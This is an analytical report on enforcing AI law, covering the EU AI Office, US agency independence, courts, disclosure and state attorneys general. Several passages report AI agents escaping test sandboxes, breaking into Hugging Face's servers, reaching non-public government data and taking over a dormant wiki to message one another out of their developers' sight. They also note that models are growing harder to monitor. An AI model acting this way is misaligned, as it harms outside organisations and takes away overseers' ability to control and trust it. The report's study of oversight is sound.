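The rules are stricter for the largest models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and its developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical or biological incidents.

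The Office's powers increase in steps, starting with information requests under Article 91. If the answers fall short, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and then ask for the source code, according to Lawfare. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a company to reduce a risk, limit a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls when a reporter asked about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked that power to specific incidents before.

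The maximum fine can take a larger share of turnover from small developers. The fixed amount of €15 million exceeds 3 percent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of it. According to Mondaq, the same maximum applies to a company that ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer. Lawfare gave a lower limit of 1 percent or €7.5 million for that offense, but Mondaq attributes those figures to a different article, which covers AI systems.

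Companies can influence how closely the Office watches them by signing its Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signers and that other companies should expect more information requests.

### Promoting and policing in one office

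A Commission official told Soares that the Office has 145 staff in six teams. About half of them, 72, are on the compliance and safety teams, and some of the Office's other work is promotional. It organized the Apply AI Summit, held in Brussels on November 17, eleven days after it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their escaped agents. The summit closed a month that the European Commission's *European AI Innovation Month* describes as a showcase for AI in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who speaks for the Office on enforcement, also presented the Commission's plan for spreading AI through European industry. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she described its goal as "to spark innovation and make our businesses more competitive around the world".

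The AI Office has a mixed mandate to promote and regulate AI, but its two jobs conflict less directly than those of the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and licensed the same reactor builders. The Office mainly promotes European companies that make or use AI, while most of the developers it has to watch most closely are American. The two jobs still conflict if the Office wants to restrict an American model that thousands of European businesses depend on. They also conflict over Mistral, a French developer that is both a European success and subject to the rules.

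The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so its leaders have to consider how a foreign government might react to a decision about one of that country's companies.

### Threats from Washington

President Trump threatened the EU over its €890 million fine on Google and accused it of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports. The EU imposed the fine under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, worried that the US administration would treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, according to the Swedish site Dagens PS.

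The Commission still regulated American companies despite the threats. On August 31 it brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026)). On December 2 it used the same law to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

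However, these steps are weak evidence of political independence. The Commission had little choice, because ChatGPT had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU, the law's threshold for closer scrutiny. Questions also burden a company far less than a fine or a restriction on its model, and the Commission has not yet imposed either under the AI Act.

The November midterm elections may have eased the pressure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules, hoping that the Democrats' victory had weakened Trump. If the Commission opens formal proceedings in December, critics could say it waited for the vote, but it had already sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

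### Competitiveness and the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the Office gained its powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028.

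Virkkunen opposed a delay in September 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. But she also stressed that technical standards had to be ready and national authorities in place. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. Neither condition was met on time, and the final law gives these as the reasons for the delay, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Pressure from business may also have contributed, since competitiveness was one of the Commission's main concerns at the time.

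The Omnibus also differs from the retreats at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where leaders weakened enforcement of laws that stayed the same. The EU's legislators changed the dates openly, and officials can't enforce rules that don't yet apply. The legislators left the Office's powers over general-purpose models intact and expanded its role. It now also supervises AI systems whose makers developed the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms. According to Mondaq, its staff can inspect the premises of companies responsible for these systems and interview people there. The Omnibus also banned nudification apps from December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

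The extra work may affect enforcement more than the delay does, because the same small staff must now cover both models and systems.

### Calls for speed, and a warning about headlines

In a letter sent before August, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organize the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months, a period ending by early February 2027, would probably set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had already complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in was "silence".

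In November, three nonprofit groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the regulator would have only the companies' own documents and would learn little, however quickly it moved.

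Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, told reporters that the Commission should resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, and that headlines shouldn't steer its choices, according to Dagens PS. Touzet, who wanted the Office to focus on the most capable models, also warned against neglecting biological risks just because no visible incident had occurred.

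The Office's record partly supports this warning. Copyright and training data made up about half the subject matter of its August requests and had little to do with the summer's hacking. Since October, though, most of its publicly known questions under the general-purpose rules have concerned the incidents or the companies' security. The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*.

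Outsiders can't tell whether this took time away from other work, because the Office doesn't publish how its staff divide their time. Its new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models could help it find problems that never reach the news (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

### From dialogue to formal questions

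In its first year of supervising model developers, the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explain how they manage risks and the Office asks for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Officials plan to use formal powers where talks aren't enough. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, also says that supervision before August was very cooperative.

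The prospect of formal powers gave officials some leverage even before those powers began. In May 2026, when access was still voluntary, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came too late. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By June Anthropic had offered ENISA access, and by September 10 the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The approaching deadline may have helped, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with European officials.

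#### When did the first requests go out?

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. It is the best source for the exact day because Mätzler represents developers who deal with the Office. Mondaq's date of August 29 is too late, since Virkkunen told Euractiv on August 26 that the Commission had used its powers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn the weekend of August 29, which may explain Mondaq's date.

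The requests on safety covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor a model after release. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that the requests on copyright and training data alone went to more than 30 companies. But on September 1 the Commission said that more than 30 companies in total had received requests on either safety or copyright and training data (Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)). It has not published a list, so outsiders cannot confirm how many companies received each kind of request.

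Mätzler reports that each letter was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer can expect another request, and only then risks a fine. The Office therefore began with its mildest formal tool.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. This approach saves staff time, but companies with the most serious incidents may have received formal questions later than companies that had only failed to publish a form. The Commission would not say in September whether it had sent OpenAI or Anthropic a formal request.

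#### OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites an October Euronews report that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on October 9 that the Office was asking, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

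Bloomberg's sources say that the October requests also covered the hacking incidents. On November 9, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent its specific questions about them on November 6, according to ECO. The Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Office still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

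One incident raises the simpler issue of whether a company reported it on time. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when it had done so (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the takeover. The Office could judge whether the report was late mostly by comparing dates.

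The formal proceedings that Bloomberg reported on December 4 could slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission would still confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Was the Office cautious, or just constrained?

#### Staff

Press reports in July put the team at 36 or 38 people. Commission figures show that it was not entirely new, although *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the 38 as newly assembled. Virkkunen had told Parliament in June that the Office's safety unit had more than 40 people, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The official who spoke to Soares in July said it had 38. Someone may have left, or the two may have counted differently.

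By either count the Office is small for its job. Its 34 compliance staff, who also had other duties, sent questions to more than 30 companies. Pour Demain, a nonprofit that later joined the November letter, had recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. EU pay scales make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it would have had trouble evaluating a model without outside help.

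The staff shortage is partly a political choice, since the EU's leaders decide the budget. But the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement in 2027, which suggests its leaders want the Office to do more.

#### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, but not "testing in real world conditions" (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026)). Lawyers doubt that the Office has authority over incidents that happened during internal tests.

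Besides treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment, as Bloomberg's sources suggested, the Commission has two possible ways around the exemption. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. The Commission could also argue that an agent attacking another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions. OpenAI would answer that it meant to test the models in isolation and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

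This uncertainty gives the Commission good reason to prepare carefully, because a loss in court could put all internal testing outside its authority. But the uncertainty can't explain inaction over missing training-data summaries, because the Act requires those summaries for models already on the market.

#### The usual pace

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the closest comparison. The duties of the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare. If proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic open by January, the AI Office will have kept roughly the same pace with fewer people and less experience. The Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations and proceedings on July 20, two weeks before its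 AI Act powers began, which suggests that it intended to use them (Sorainen (2026)).

The Commission may also have been cautious toward American platforms under the Digital Services Act, so enforcing the AI Act at the same pace wouldn't rule out caution now.

#### Which decisions would tell them apart?

So far, no public evidence shows that anyone had political reasons for stopping the Office from opening a case. Such evidence would rarely be public, but the Commission's next decisions should help show which explanations are more likely.

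| Explanation | Decisions that would support it | Decisions that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political caution | American companies get more talks while others with the same failings face proceedings | A fine or restriction on an American company during a trade dispute |
| Too few staff | Paperwork cases advance while model evaluations wait, and both speed up after hiring | No change after new staff arrive |
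| Legal limits | Cases about released models but none about escapes during tests | Proceedings over the escapes, or inaction on released models too |
| Step-by-step procedure | Questions lead to proceedings, then to findings or binding commitments | Round after round of questions with no decision |

The missing training-data summaries may be the best test, because many companies have the same duty and the facts are easy to check. Suppose that by spring ten companies, six of them American, still have not published a summary, and the Office pursues three. If all three were non-American, that would suggest caution toward American companies. Random selection would produce that result only about 3 percent of the time, and choosing the developers of the most capable models would probably mean pursuing mostly American ones. Another explanation would be that the American companies had been cooperating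 in talks and the others had not. To rule that out, the Commission would have to publish its reasons for closing or continuing each case.

A settlement, with binding commitments instead of a fine, would be harder to interpret. The Commission might prefer one to avoid a public fight with Washington or to fix the problem sooner. The terms would help distinguish these motives. The Office could check whether OpenAI had kept a promise to let outside experts test its isolation systems by a fixed date, but it could not check a promise to "strengthen safeguards".

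## What can keep enforcement tied to the law?

People outside the European Commission can't yet tell whether politics has slowed the AI Office. Other regulators' motives are usually just as hard to see, so a safeguard is more useful if it works without proof of motive. Some safeguards change the regulator's job. Congress did this when it split the Atomic Energy Commission and when it banned tax collection quotas. Four others leave the job unchanged: protection from firing, court review, disclosure, and a second enforcer with power over the same companies.

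### Protection from firing

Officials who can't be fired over a case have less reason to fear pressure from the White House. Congress gave the FTC's commissioners that protection in 1914. The five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit on removal in 1935, in Humphrey's Executor v. United States.

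The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rebecca Slaughter was one of the two Democratic commissioners President Trump had fired in March 2025. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. The FTC uses it when it writes rules, judges companies in its own proceedings, and decides whom to sue. Roberts placed enforcement discretion, the power to decide whom to sue, at the core of executive power. He also argued that protecting commissioners from the president does not free them from politics, because it tends to make them more dependent on Congress. The FTC's history gives this argument some support, since Weingast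 and Moran found that its cases in the 1960s and 1970s followed the views of a Senate subcommittee.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that Congress and presidents of both parties had long agreed to keep some work at a distance from party politics. She relied on the 1935 opinion's point that officials who can be fired at will can't be expected to resist the will of the person who can fire them. In her view, the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

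Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that the president now also controls the agencies' power to make rules and judge cases. Congress could take that power back only with enough votes to override a veto. Gorsuch wants courts to be stricter about vague statutes. That could affect AI enforcement, because every federal consumer case against an AI company relies on the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which Roberts called "startlingly abstract".

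The ruling removed only commissioners' protection from firing. The fixed terms and the limit of three commissioners from one party survive, but a president can leave the other party's seats empty, as Trump has. A minority commissioner can't stop a case but can publish a dissent, and since the firings the FTC has had no commissioner from the other party to write one. Mayer Brown expects the decision to reach other commissions, such as those for energy and consumer products (*Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court did not decide whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve or to specialized courts such as the Tax Court. In a separate case on the same day, it kept a Federal Reserve governor in office while she fights her removal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

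#### Did the protection change enforcement?

There is little evidence that making agencies independent kept their enforcement tied to the law. When Berry and Gersen wrote *Agency Design and Political Control*, they found virtually no empirical work linking an agency's design to how it responds to politicians. Studies of single agencies suggest that independent commissions still followed presidents. In 1982 Terry Moe examined the National Labor Relations Board, the SEC and the FTC, all independent, and found that their enforcement shifted from one administration to the next.

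In *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023), Devins and Lewis report surveys of managers in independent and ordinary agencies under Presidents Obama and Trump. They conclude that independence neither defeats presidential control, as Republicans think, nor brings expertise and influence, as Democrats assume. In their earlier *Not So Independent Agencies*, they had expected to find that presidents were losing control of commissions as appointments slowed, but the data suggested that control was growing.

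The chair's powers help explain these results. The legal scholar Phillips examined every federal executive-branch commission and found that most have a strong chair, and that the other members can restrict the chair in fewer than one in five. The president picks the FTC's chair. Trump had also ordered independent agencies in February 2025 to send their significant regulatory plans to the White House for review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Declaration of No Independence* (2025).

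Political insulation has its best record at central banks. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no visible harm to growth. But a central bank can aim at one number that everybody can check, and an AI regulator has no comparable target. Insulation also clearly weakens democratic control, because an elected president can do little about a protected official who neglects the law.

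### Courts

A company that an agency sues can defend itself before a judge, but people harmed by an agency's decision not to sue usually can't get a judge to review that decision, mainly because of Heckler v. Chaney (1985). In that case, death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals.

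Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that an agency has to judge whether a violation occurred, whether a case would succeed, and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere, and that it knows more about these questions than a court does. An agency also doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act, and courts had long left similar choices to prosecutors.

United States v. Texas (2023) added the obstacle of standing, the rule that plaintiffs must show an injury a court can recognize and remedy. Texas and Louisiana sued over the Biden administration's immigration guidelines, which concentrated arrests on people who were dangerous or had recently crossed the border. The states argued that the statute said officials "shall" arrest others too, and that the policy cost them money. They lost 8–1. Five justices held that a plaintiff ordinarily has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes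 somebody else. That rule now also protects much of the EPA's restraint in enforcing pollution law from legal challenge.

Plaintiffs still have a few ways in:

- A statute can state when an agency must act. In 1975 the Court let a union member challenge the Labor Department's refusal to contest a union election, because the law told the department to sue once it found probable cause.
- An agency can abandon its duty altogether. In Adams v. Richardson (1973), a federal appeals court found that officials had for years failed to cut off money to segregated schools and colleges.
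- Congress can let private people sue the violator, as it does in the Clean Air Act.
- Plaintiffs can challenge the loss of an agency's money instead of a missing case. California Attorney General's Office's *A Sobering Milestone* (2026) says that a court stopped the Trump administration from starving the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau of funds after states sued.

The Adams case is the best evidence that courts can revive enforcement. The drawback is that unelected judges were deciding how an agency spent its time, and they supervised the government's civil rights enforcement through four presidencies, until December 1987.

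Under Heckler, the exception for abandoned duties applies only when an agency has "consciously and expressly" adopted an extreme policy. Leaders who write down their policy of not enforcing a law are therefore easier to sue than leaders who give the same instruction orally.

None of these openings helps much with AI. Neither Section 5 of the FTC Act nor the EU's AI Act specifies when officials must bring a case, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53.

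Courts are better at checking officials who punish the wrong target, because the target can sue. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, a federal court ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it spoke out on AI policy and refused some military uses of its model. The government can appeal, and a different court declined to suspend the label in a parallel case, citing deference to military decisions. OpenAI would find it much harder to win on its complaint that California singled it out. Under United States v. Armstrong (1996), a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must show that the government spared others in the same position and did so for an improper reason.

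### Disclosure

Published rules and case records let outsiders compare what an agency does with what it has promised. Researchers used them to spot the drop in EPA lawsuits and the changing mix of immigration arrests. These records seldom show why officials passed over a case, but an auditor with access to the agency's files can sometimes find out.

For example, in 2012 members of Congress complained that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was holding up applications for tax-exempt status from conservative groups. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the files and reported in May 2013 that staff had picked out applications with words such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots" in their names. Of 296 potentially political applications, 160 were still open at the end of 2012, some after more than three years. Within six weeks of the report, the acting commissioner had lost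 his job, and the IRS had suspended its lists of screening terms and given many of the waiting groups a faster route to approval.

The audit covered only what Congress had asked about. A second audit in 2017 found that staff had also screened for terms associated with the left, such as "Progressive" and "Occupy". The scandal also seems to have made the IRS timid. ProPublica reported in 2019 that the agency had not revoked any group's tax exemption since 2015 for breaking the limits on political spending. The first audit corrected misdirected enforcement, but it may also have contributed to there being too little enforcement afterward.

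Inspectors general work inside the branch they audit, and the president can fire them. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the EPA's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Government Accountability Office is more independent of the president because it works for Congress.

Publicity can also help a small staff improve compliance at more companies than it can inspect. The economist Matthew Johnson found in 2020 that one OSHA press release about a workplace's violations improved compliance at similar workplaces nearby as much as 210 inspections would have. There are so few leading AI developers that each would probably read about every case against the others.

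So far, the closest thing to an audit in AI has depended on the company's permission. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities weeks before that period. They also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. Their report could describe what the agents did but not whether the company had ignored warnings, which an enforcer most needs to know.

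Voters lose nothing from disclosure and may benefit from it. Its main drawback is weaker enforcement, since a company that knows exactly what an agency will overlook can keep its violations just within that limit.

### A second enforcer

When one enforcer holds back, another with its own legal powers can act. California tried to create such an enforcer for frontier AI but found that its new law did not fit the first big case.

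In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed SB 53, which required neither. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had also narrowed several kinds of reportable incidents in the bill to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the state keeps these confidential. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that such reports could become a formality unless officials analyze and share them.

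SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, for two reasons. The law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's emergency services office, which receives the reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

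Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older laws, serving OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and suing it on November 16. His office said the company still had not answered detailed questions about other incidents when he sued, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

The suit rests on two laws, according to International Business Times UK. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents access other organizations' systems, including non-public data on Australian government websites. The state also invokes public nuisance law, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe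 testing.

The nuisance claim is the riskier of the two. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out one against an opioid maker in 2021. The older laws also carry smaller penalties. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 at $1 million, so the state would have to prove 400 violations at $2,500 each to match it.

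The democratic objection to this approach is that legislators bargained over which incidents SB 53 should cover, and a lawsuit under general law lets the attorney general act on an incident they left out. Bonta's best answer is that the legislature never exempted AI companies from the laws that apply to every other business.

#### Elected enforcers

Voters elect the attorneys general of 43 states, so these officials respond to political signals of their own. Bonta announced his hundredth lawsuit against the Trump administration in October 2026, an average of about one every six days. His office titled its announcement of the OpenAI suit *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He filed the suit 13 days after an election in which his office was on the ballot, though he had announced the investigation and the subpoena before the election.

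Partisanship alone doesn't explain the states' interest in OpenAI. In June, Florida, which has a Republican attorney general, became the first state to sue the company over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. By November, at least eight states had sued over such harms, the Associated Press reports. These enforcers are more likely to neglect a danger that voters don't notice, such as poor security around a model's weights, than one that involves children.

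#### Federal pressure on the states

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to eliminate state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge them, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers what followed. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on courts, Congress, and how easily states are intimidated.

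The administration got its clearest result in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law's approach to discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. Federal pressure was not the only reason, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024 (National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

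Elsewhere, states have mostly kept regulating AI. A federal judge refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In August the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Illinois passed the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

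A federal statute would be a bigger threat than the order. One version of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place laws that apply to everyone. California might then be unable to close the gap in SB 53, though suits like Bonta's could continue. One of the bill's two sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, and Democrats take over the House in January.

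### Which safeguards suit AI?

| Safeguard | Against too little enforcement | Against misdirected enforcement | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from firing | Helps only if officials want to enforce | Lets officials refuse an improper order | Officials, and often Congress |
| Courts | Weak, except where a statute sets a clear duty | Strong, because the target can sue | Judges |
| Disclosure | Exposes it but can't order a case | Exposes it, especially through audits | Voters and the press |
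| Second enforcer | Strong if its law covers the conduct | Weak, and it can add a bias of its own | Another set of voters |

The shortage of AI experts affects how useful each safeguard is. Protecting officials from firing does little good if nobody in the office can tell whether a test environment is secure. Judges know even less about this, so a deception claim is a more practical basis for an early AI case than a direct challenge to how a company runs its tests.

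Disclosure suits AI best because it lets people outside government supply the expertise that regulators lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check it. The checking is the weak part, since a state assembly member said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

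Few people could do that checking. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports. Another went to Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers went to OpenAI.
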